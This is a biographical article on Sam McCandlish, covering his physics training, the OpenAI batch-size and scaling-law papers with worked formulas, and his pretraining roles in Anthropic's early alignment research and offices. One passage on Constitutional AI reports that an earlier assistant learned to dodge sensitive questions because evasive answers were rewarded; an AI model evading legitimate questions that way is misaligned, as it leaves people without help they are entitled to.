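# Sam McCandlish: scaling-law researcher, Anthropic co-founder, first chief technology officer and chief architect

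## McCandlish's career and offices, from physics to Anthropic

Sam McCandlish is a machine-learning researcher and theoretical physicist who in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models. As chief architect, he leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He was previously chief technology officer (CTO) and, until October 2024, Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who sees that Anthropic carries out its policy on catastrophic risks. Before Anthropic, he worked at OpenAI, where he built a research group that studied how neural networks improve as they get larger and train on more data.

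These posts have given McCandlish formal responsibility in two decisions that a leading AI company has to make, namely how to train its next model and what safeguards that model needs before it is trained or released. He also shares control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, sets out a structure in which the seven co-founders jointly cast 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Varghese, in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?*, put the November 2026 listing at $81.3 billion, the biggest on record, and Anthropic's valuation at about $1.5 trillion. McCandlish's remaining stake was worth $19.92 billion at the offer price, similar to the other founders' stakes, which ranged from $19.69 billion to $19.99 billion.

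The biographical record on McCandlish is thin for someone in this position. Much of the available information about the early career comes from people directories and an unreviewed Wikipedia draft, which sometimes contradict one another. This account uses them where there is no better source and relies on Anthropic's own documents for the later offices.

### Physics

The fullest outline of McCandlish's education is *Sam McCandlish*, an entry in the company directory The Org. It lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics and a master's in physics from Brandeis University in Massachusetts, followed by a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford. At Brandeis, McCandlish researched active matter (collections of units that propel themselves, such as swimming bacteria), biological self-assembly, gravitational microlensing and quantum field theory. The doctorate was on quantum gravity,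 tensor networks and tomography. Tensor networks represent the state of many interacting quantum particles as a web of small tables of numbers, because the full description would be too large to store.

McCandlish then took a postdoctoral position at Boston University with the Simons Bootstrap Collaboration. The bootstrap is a method in which physicists try to work out a quantum theory's properties from the requirement that it be consistent, without solving its equations directly.

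Two other profiles, Wikipedia's *Sam McCandlish* and Neuronfeed's *Sam McCandlish*, also list Brandeis and Stanford. This is mild support at best, since compilers of such profiles often copy from each other. The Org's entry also looks poorly maintained. It describes McCandlish as CTO of Anthropic, but also as a current fellow at Boston University whose colleagues at OpenAI work with him every day. It is probably right about which universities he attended, but it is poor evidence for dates.

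The publications are firmer evidence. The Wikipedia draft lists a 2018 article in *Physical Review Letters* that McCandlish wrote with Czech, Lamprou and Sully on AdS/CFT, a proposed equivalence between a theory of gravity in a certain curved space and a quantum theory without gravity on that space's boundary. The article concerns how to compare the quantum descriptions of neighbouring regions on the boundary. McCandlish's first OpenAI paper came out in the same year, so the move from physics to AI happened in or shortly before 2018.

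Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and Dario Amodei, who has a physics degree, also moved from physics to AI. Both were McCandlish's co-authors on the OpenAI paper and later founded Anthropic with him.

### OpenAI

According to Neuronfeed, McCandlish was a research lead at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. The Org says he belonged to the company's safety team and also set up a group to study how machine learning works and what changes as models grow. It is unclear from The Org's wording whether this scaling group was part of the safety team. Varghese, writing in 2026, also credits McCandlish with building and leading the group, so The Org, a directory, is not the only source for his role in it.

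The group studied scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. The Org's profile credits this work with predicting, and helping to prepare, results such as GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. This summary is generous, since several people did the research, and it reads like a biography that McCandlish might have supplied himself. Tom Brown, who also became a co-founder of Anthropic, led the engineering work on GPT-3.

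### Leaving OpenAI and founding Anthropic

A group of OpenAI employees left in late 2020 and set up Anthropic the following year. Accounts of their reasons differ slightly. Fortune (2025) reported that they were concerned, in part, that OpenAI under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was putting too much into commercial products and too little into safety research. An undated Fortune profile, *Daniela and Dario Amodei*, says the Amodei siblings reportedly believed that OpenAI had changed direction after taking an investment from Microsoft. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) cites disagreements over how to develop AI safely as Dario Amodei's reason for leaving.

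Amodei gave a milder account in remarks that Matuschak (2023) transcribed in *Anthropic AI*. He described the group as making a focused bet, inside a larger organisation, on "scaling plus safety", meaning safety research that took larger models to be a big part of the path to general AI. He said they eventually concluded that it would be better to have an organisation devoted entirely to this bet, which could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind.

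The quarrel described in press accounts is compatible with the preference Amodei describes. People who want to make every strategic decision themselves have usually disliked some of the decisions made for them, and a founder speaking in public has reason to be diplomatic about a former employer. Amodei's version does help explain the makeup of the group. McCandlish had worked on both large models and safety, so he was an obvious recruit if the founders wanted to combine the two, whereas a scaling specialist would be an odd choice if they only wanted to escape commercial pressure. But these reasons come from Amodei or the founders as a group, and attributing them to McCandlish himself would be a guess.

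All seven of Anthropic's co-founders still worked there in late 2026. McCandlish was chief architect, Dario Amodei was chief executive, and Daniela Amodei was president and chair of the board. Kaplan was chief science officer and Brown was chief compute officer. Jack Clark was head of public benefit, and Chris Olah led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

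### The offices and their dates

There is only weak evidence that McCandlish was CTO from Anthropic's founding. Neuronfeed's profile dates the title to 2021, but the earliest dated use that can be traced is in a 2024 Business Insider article, known only through the Wikipedia draft. According to the draft, Business Insider also named McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, a post he gave up that October, so the article probably appeared before then.

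One hint that McCandlish became CTO before 2024 is The Org's undated entry, which lists the title next to a headcount of 11 to 50 employees. That is much closer to Anthropic's size in its first year or so than in 2024, but the directory could have updated the title and left an old headcount in place. McCandlish was CTO by 2024 and may have been for some years before.

Neuronfeed also lists McCandlish as a former chief science officer, but this claim is even weaker. When Anthropic announced that Rahul Patil, formerly of Stripe, would be its new CTO, it described McCandlish as "previously CTO" and mentioned no scientific title. Fortune in February 2025 and Varghese in November 2026 both gave the title of chief science officer to Kaplan. Neuronfeed may have confused the two co-founders, who worked on the same research. Alternatively, the young company may have used its titles loosely, and McCandlish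 may have held this one for a while. Without a primary source, the title does not belong in a list of his offices.

McCandlish's present title, chief architect, is better established. Anthropic gave him the title in an announcement that the Wikipedia draft dates to October 2025, and Varghese still used it at the time of the listing thirteen months later.

| Dates | Office | Source |
|---|---|---|
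| Before OpenAI; exact years uncertain | Postdoctoral fellow, Boston University | The Org |
| 2018 to 2020 | Research lead, OpenAI | Neuronfeed for the dates; The Org for the title |
| 2021 | Co-founder, Anthropic | The Week for the year; Varghese for the list of founders |
| By 2024, to October 2025 | Chief technology officer, Anthropic | Wikipedia, citing Business Insider, for 2024; Anthropic for the handover |
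| Until October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Wikipedia, citing Anthropic |
| Since October 2025 | Chief architect, Anthropic | Anthropic for the appointment; Varghese for November 2026 |
| From the listing of November 2026 | Member of the Founder LLC, the company that casts the founders' joint vote | Anthropic's registration statement |

### The vocabulary of model training

McCandlish's research and his later jobs both concern training language models. The terms pretraining, loss, parameters, compute and batch recur in any account of this work.

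A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Later stages refine the pretrained model for particular tasks. One of these is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and is adjusted to favour the kinds that score well.

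Loss measures how bad the predictions are. Suppose the text reads "the kettle began to boil", and the model, having seen the first four words, gives "boil" a probability of 0.10. The usual formula takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word:

loss = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

If more training raises the probability to 0.50, the loss on this word falls to about 0.69. It would reach zero only if the model gave the right word a probability of 1. Researchers report the average loss over many words, preferably from text not used in training.

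Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training consists of changing them. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Imagine a toy model with 1,000 parameters and a training text of 60,000 words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. The total number of operations is the compute:

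6 × 1,000 × 60,000 = 360 million operations

A laptop could do that in under a second. By the same formula, training with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute, which is why large models are so expensive.

The batch is the set of examples that the model processes before each adjustment. If every word to be predicted counts as one example, the toy model processes its text once in 600 steps with a batch size of 100, or in 60 steps with a batch size of 1,000. Both use the same compute because the model makes the same number of predictions. However, the examples within a batch do not depend on one another, so ten machines can share the larger batch and finish each step about as fast as one machine finishes a step with the smaller batch. The whole run then takes roughly a tenth as long.

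However, the model now gets 60 adjustments instead of 600, so this helps only if each one is much better. Averaging over more examples does improve each adjustment up to a point, because a few examples give only a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. Once the estimate is clear, further examples add almost nothing and the extra machines are wasted. McCandlish studied where that point lies in a 2018 paper at OpenAI.

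## The research on batch size and scaling laws at OpenAI

In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) wanted to predict in advance how large a batch is worth using. At the time, researchers mostly learned this by trial and error. They had trained image classifiers on batches of tens of thousands of examples and agents for the video game Dota 2 on batches of over a million, and they had little theory to explain the difference.

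McCandlish was the paper's first author and did the work as an OpenAI Fellow. Kaplan was then at Johns Hopkins University. OpenAI's Dota team made the measurements on its own game-playing agents.

### The gradient noise scale

For each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. The true gradient is the average over all possible examples. A batch gives only an estimate of it, because the gradient varies from one example to the next.

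The gradient noise scale compares this disagreement with the size of the true gradient:

noise scale = variance of the gradient across examples ÷ squared length of the true gradient

The variance here is summed over all parameters. If it is 4,000 and the squared length of the true gradient is 4, the noise scale is 1,000. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the batch size. With 10 examples, the remaining variance is 400, a hundred times the squared length of the true gradient, so the step is mostly noise. With 1,000 examples, it is 4, equal to the squared length. With 100,000, it is 0.04, but most of those examples are wasted because the estimate was already good with far fewer.

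McCandlish and his co-authors made this intuition precise by approximating the loss near the current parameters as a quadratic function and working out the best step a program can take with a noisy gradient. The expected improvement is:

fall in loss = largest possible fall ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it almost doubles the progress made in each step. When the two are equal, a step achieves half the largest possible fall in the loss. Increasing the batch beyond that point helps less and less, so the noise scale should predict the critical batch size.

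The exact version of the noise scale also weights each direction by how sharply the loss curves in that direction, which takes a lot of computation. The simple ratio matches it only if the loss curves equally in all directions. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic but mostly uses the simple ratio, because measuring it during training takes almost no extra computation.

A whole training run consists of many such steps. For a run that reaches a given loss in S steps after processing E examples, the paper derives this trade-off:

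(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach that loss with any batch size, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. A run at this batch size exceeds both minimums by the same factor, so the two brackets are equal. Their product is 1, so each bracket is 1, and the run takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

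For an imaginary task with a minimum of 1,000 steps and a minimum of 1 million examples, the critical batch size is 1,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the steps by more than 80% and less than doubles the compute. Going from the second to the third cuts another 900 steps but uses more than five times as much compute.

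The researchers tested the theory on eight tasks, including classifying handwritten digits and photographs, predicting text, and playing Atari games and Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each, and compared the critical batch size they found with the noise scale. The two agreed to within roughly a factor of ten, while the critical batch size ranged from 20, for a small model that reconstructs images of house numbers, to over 10 million, for the five-player version of Dota 2.

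The top of that range is less certain than the rest because the full set of Dota runs would have been too expensive, so the paper uses the Dota team's actual batch size as a lower bound. The image-reconstruction models were also an exception, with a noise scale well below the critical batch size.

The noise scale also grew during training, often by a factor of ten or more, and at a given loss it was about the same for small and large models. Both findings mattered later. In its summary of the work, OpenAI concluded that neural network training "need not be considered a mysterious art".

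### The 2020 scaling laws

McCandlish and Kaplan then took the same approach to the performance of language models, fitting simple formulas to many training runs. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they and their colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The models were mostly Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

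The paper lists what each of its ten authors contributed. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and are listed as equal contributors. Tom Henighan contributed experiments on an older type of network. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the Transformer code. Radford also worked on the datasets with Jeff Wu and Benjamin Chess, and Dario Amodei provided guidance.

Their main result was that loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For parameters, the fit was:

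loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ number of parameters)^0.076

A model with 100 million parameters should therefore reach a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion parameters about 2.38. Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the loss by 16%, because 10^−0.076 is 0.84. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 5.9% to 9.3%. Another tenfold increase would cut the loss by 16% again.

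| Quantity that limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

The returns diminish steeply. At an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. The laws were useful because they were regular. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models cheaply and estimate what a much larger one would achieve. The model's shape mattered much less than its scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

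The compute law depends on the 2018 paper. Most of the runs used batches of about 524,000 tokens, which was too large for some models and too small for others. The researchers used the trade-off between steps and examples to estimate how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch. This correction changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050, and they trusted the corrected trend for predictions.

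They also found that the critical batch size roughly doubled with every 13% fall in loss, regardless of model size. For these calculations they used direct measurements of the critical batch size rather than the noise scale, although the two roughly matched.

### The advice to build larger models, and GPT-3

A laboratory with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more text, or do both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. They also advised stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

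OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which came out four months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) cites the scaling-law analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling study, and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

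McCandlish co-authored the GPT-3 paper with 30 others. Its contributions statement credits Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to help guide decisions about model size and data. This is much better evidence of McCandlish's role than the directory profile that credits McCandlish's group with helping to prepare GPT-3. However, the credit is for a forecast and advice, and the statement credits other people with building the training system and running the experiments.

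The GPT-3 team also used the batch-size research, measuring the gradient noise scale during training to help choose the batch size, which was 3.2 million tokens for the largest model. They started each run with a much smaller batch and increased it over the first few billion tokens. The loss stayed close to the power law for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the original scaling-law study.

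Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematical problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. McCandlish was the last of the paper's 19 authors. They found similar curves, with the loss falling as a power law towards a constant above zero, which they interpreted as the part of the data that no model could predict. The best model size again grew in proportion to compute raised to a power of about 0.7.

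### DeepMind's correction

The advice on how to divide compute turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute.

The difference adds up quickly. Take a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and suppose that its developer now has 100 times more compute:

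| Recommendation | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 29 billion (29 times more) | 69 billion (3.5 times more) |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 10 billion (10 times more) | 200 billion (10 times more) |

DeepMind tested its version by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests and, being smaller, took less compute to run. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

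In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that if data grew as slowly as they recommended, their compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than their data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would conflict at around a trillion parameters, with a wide margin of error, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. In hindsight, it seems more likely that the recommended growth in data was too slow.

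Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink as training goes on. OpenAI had not matched this schedule to the length of each run. Two studies from 2024 offer other explanations. In one of them, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to OpenAI leaving out the embeddings, combined with the small size of its models. When they simulated DeepMind's study under those conditions, they got an exponent close to OpenAI's.

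One small model in the 2020 paper had 2 layers and a width of 128, which gives about 390,000 parameters by OpenAI's count, which excluded embeddings. The embeddings for its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens added another 6.4 million, 16 times as many. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the embeddings add only about 5%. The counted parameters therefore grew much faster than the total, which made the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it really did.

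Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then corrected the errors until they got DeepMind's. They found three causes for the difference. OpenAI had left out the compute used by the model's final layer, which is related to the embedding problem. It had not tuned the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) separately for each model size. It had also used too long a warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero.

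OpenAI's standard warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. But at Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 10 million parameters would be trained on only about 200 million tokens in total. Porian and colleagues found that carefully decaying the learning rate was not essential, contrary to DeepMind's explanation.

These are measurement errors at the small end of the range, and they undermined the recommendation much more than the basic finding. DeepMind also found that loss falls predictably as parameters and data increase, and it corrected OpenAI's advice using the same method of fitting curves to many small runs.

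### Critical batch size after 2025

Researchers still use the critical batch size, but the noise scale has done less well as a way to estimate it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each of several saved copies of a partly trained model for another 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size that did not noticeably worsen the loss.

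The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, far more than the factor of ten that the 2018 paper allowed for, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point to two of the original assumptions: that the loss curves equally in all directions, and that training uses plain gradient steps, whereas language models are normally trained with Adam, a more complicated optimizer.

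Their measurements still had a practical use. They trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps by starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the critical size grew. In 2018, McCandlish and his co-authors had analysed the benefits of changing the batch size during training, and GPT-3 had also used a growing batch.

Later papers mostly agree with this division. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition but not an exact estimator. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements on vision, language and image-generating models, supports one of the original predictions, that models of different sizes have roughly the same noise scale at the same loss. If so, developers could measure it on a small model to help set the batch size for a large one.

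It is less clear what determines the critical batch size. OpenAI's 2020 law predicts it from the loss alone. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law from Zhang and colleagues that depends mainly on the number of training tokens. It gives about 0.4 million tokens per batch for a run of 1 billion tokens and about 4 million for a run of 152 billion. The two laws often agree, since longer training lowers the loss, but they differ when a small and a large model train on the same amount of text. The larger model reaches a lower loss, so OpenAI's law would give it a larger batch, while Zhang's would give both models about the same. The similar curves for the two OLMo models support Zhang's law, but they cover only two model sizes.

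### Loss as a measure of progress in 2026

Loss curves returned to public debate in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, was on the Dota team that contributed measurements to the 2018 paper. He argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

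METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The probability a model typically assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% at the later one.

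The 2020 scaling laws do not predict this. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by the same percentage each time, so the absolute drops should slowly shrink. Either compute grew much faster, training became more efficient, or the earlier models had fallen behind what was possible.

The last explanation has considerable support. In a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released several improvements at once in about March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If pretraining stalled for that long, part of the sevenfold acceleration is catching up, and the new rate may not last. Mowshowitz also noted that a change in how the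 models split text into tokens might have distorted the comparison.

Better training methods and data complicate any such comparison, because the 2020 laws describe what happens when both stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. They measured efficiency by scores on fairly easy tests, because models trained on different data are hard to compare by loss.

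Kaplan, McCandlish's co-author on both OpenAI papers, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more cautious about using loss to set limits on AI development, partly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

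## Directing model training at Anthropic, as chief technology officer and chief architect

At Anthropic, McCandlish and Kaplan applied their interest in scale to the new problem of making a language model behave well. A freshly pretrained model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since its training data contains both patterns. Three papers from 2021 and 2022 describe Anthropic's early attempts to turn such models into assistants. Each lists who did what, and these lists are the best evidence of McCandlish's part in the company's early research.

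### Seven sizes of model

The first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. It examined how far very simple methods could go towards this, and whether they worked better or worse on larger models.

To find out, they used seven Transformers with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. All seven had the same ratio of width to depth and were trained on 400 billion tokens, so differences in how a method affected them should come from their size. Training the largest took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 4,000 times as many as the smallest. It used about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3 and 20 for Chinchilla, which came out a few months later. Anthropic had therefore already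 moved away from GPT-3's balance of size and data, although training every model on the same amount of text is better suited to comparing models than to saving compute.

The simplest method was to show the model a prompt before each question, made up of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. With the prompt, larger models still did better on tests of harmlessness, apparently because they picked up the assistant's general character from the examples.

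A prompt this long takes up space and computation every time someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to give the same probabilities without the prompt as they would have given with it, a method they called context distillation. People who compared the two versions only slightly preferred the one with the actual prompt, choosing it about 53% of the time.

The effect of size was clearest in programming tests. The prompt made the smaller models worse at writing Python functions, but it made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. A researcher with only the smaller models would have concluded that good behaviour makes a model less capable. But on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt made models of all sizes slightly worse.

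The paper also compared imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers, with preference modelling, in which it learns from pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score. There was little difference between the methods when answers were either right or wrong. When answers could be ranked from poor to excellent, preference modelling did much better, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. This was encouraging for the next project, because people usually judge an assistant's replies by degree.

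### Human feedback

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether such preferences could make a model both helpful and harmless without weakening its other abilities. Crowdworkers held conversations with the models and saw two possible replies at each step. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. About once a week, they collected new choices using the improved models and trained again.

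Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to professional writers' replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real-world tasks.

The effect of this training also depended on the model's size. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse on a range of standard tests afterward. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on questions asked without solved examples, and about the same when given a few.

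The researchers also fitted a formula for the preference model's accuracy, much as McCandlish and Kaplan had done for loss at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether to spend money on larger preference models or on more human comparisons. For the helpfulness data, the fit was:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(parameters ÷ 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(comparisons ÷ 80,000)

Doubling the number of comparisons therefore improved accuracy about twice as much as doubling the number of parameters. But this pattern did not hold for preferences about summaries of text, where accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted well.

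Bai and colleagues concluded that researchers may have needed models close to the state of the art to learn the right lessons about alignment. This partly supports the bet on "scaling plus safety" that Dario Amodei gave as a reason for founding Anthropic. Alignment training stopped reducing models' performance above about 10 billion parameters, far below the size of GPT-3, so safety researchers needed fairly large models to see this, but not the largest in the world.

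### AI feedback

The third paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), examined whether a model could judge harmfulness itself, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. It addressed problems with human labels, which are expensive. A company may collect tens of thousands of them, and nobody can easily summarise what a model learns from them. The earlier assistant had also learned to dodge sensitive questions, because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers as harmless.

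Their method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of 16 principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request, and a model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these choices, and it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning as before.

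The AI model made all 182,831 comparisons used to teach harmlessness, while humans supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. In tests by crowdworkers, the new assistants were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels for both qualities, and they almost never dodged a question. It probably helped that workers in these tests were instructed to prefer an answer that explained its objections over one that was merely evasive, whereas the older human labels had probably encouraged evasion.

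Bai and colleagues again compared models of different sizes and found that writing a criticism before the revision improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. They kept the step for large models because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. On 438 questions about which of two answers was better, larger models came closer to matching preference models trained on human feedback, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with them.

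### McCandlish's credits

| Paper | Credit to McCandlish | Who led the research |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Led pretraining, often with Kaplan; led the overall synthesis of engineering and research | Kaplan conceived and led the project |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Led pretraining; advised the project | Kaplan conceived and led the project; Yuntao Bai did most of the reinforcement learning experiments |
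| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | Led pretraining with Nicholas Joseph; led development of the reinforcement learning infrastructure with Dario Amodei | Kaplan developed the main ideas with Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath; Bai did most of the experiments |

McCandlish's main contribution was the family of pretrained models of different sizes, which all of these comparisons required. The statements do not credit him with inventing any of the alignment methods, and they are detailed enough that the omission is significant. The third paper does list him among 11 colleagues whose conversations helped develop the ideas.

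It is harder to say who decided to study alignment by training models of many sizes. McCandlish and Kaplan had led the 2020 scaling-law research together, and either could have brought the approach to Anthropic. Kaplan is the more likely source for these studies because he conceived the first two projects and developed the main ideas of the third. The best evidence that McCandlish shaped the wider research programme is that the 2021 paper credits him with bringing engineering and research together, but it doesn't explain what this involved.

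The third paper's credit to Joseph shows that McCandlish shared the leadership of pretraining by the end of 2022, and "much of Anthropic's technical staff" had worked on the systems behind it. When Anthropic later described McCandlish as leading pretraining, this did not necessarily mean that he ran it alone or managed it day to day.

### The chief technology officer's job

There is little direct evidence of what McCandlish did as CTO. When Anthropic gave the title to Rahul Patil in October 2025, it put him in charge of engineering across product, compute, infrastructure, inference (running finished models to answer users), data science and security. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that McCandlish had overseen all these areas. The only existing duty of his that it named was pretraining.

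The early papers suggest that other people handled much of the engineering, at least at first. Tom Brown led engineering on the first human-feedback project, including efficient training and how fast models produced text. Nova DasSarma managed the cluster of computers that trained the models. McCandlish may have taken on more of this work as the company grew, and for part of the period he was also Responsible Scaling Officer. But the evidence suggests his job was closer to head of model training than to that of a usual CTO, who oversees most of a company's technology.

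### The reorganisation of October 2025

McCandlish became chief architect when Patil arrived. He kept responsibility for pretraining and took on research productivity and RL infrastructure. Anthropic did not define "research productivity", which presumably covers the tools and systems that let researchers run more experiments in the same time.

RL infrastructure is the software and machinery for reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning each adjustment has to wait for the model to produce new answers and for those answers to be scored, so one slow step leaves expensive chips idle. The new duty partly returned McCandlish to work he had helped lead in 2022.

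It also gave McCandlish a formal role in both main stages of training. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. But the person who runs its infrastructure does not necessarily decide which answers earn a reward.

According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires new CTO with focus on AI infrastructure*, published on 2 October 2025, Patil and McCandlish would report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The company was also bringing its product engineers into closer contact with the infrastructure and inference teams. Claude's popularity had significantly strained the company's infrastructure. 21CTO's *Anthropic Appoints Former Stripe Exec Rahul Patil as CTO* mentions new limits on how much customers could use Claude, and competition with OpenAI and Meta to build infrastructure.

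Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers by then. Patil had been CTO of the payments company Stripe and, before that, a senior engineering leader at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle. His experience was in keeping large services running, while McCandlish's published work was all about training models, so the change looks like a sensible division of labour. McCandlish lost the better-known title, but he kept the work he had led since 2021, took on more of it, and reported to the same person as Patil.

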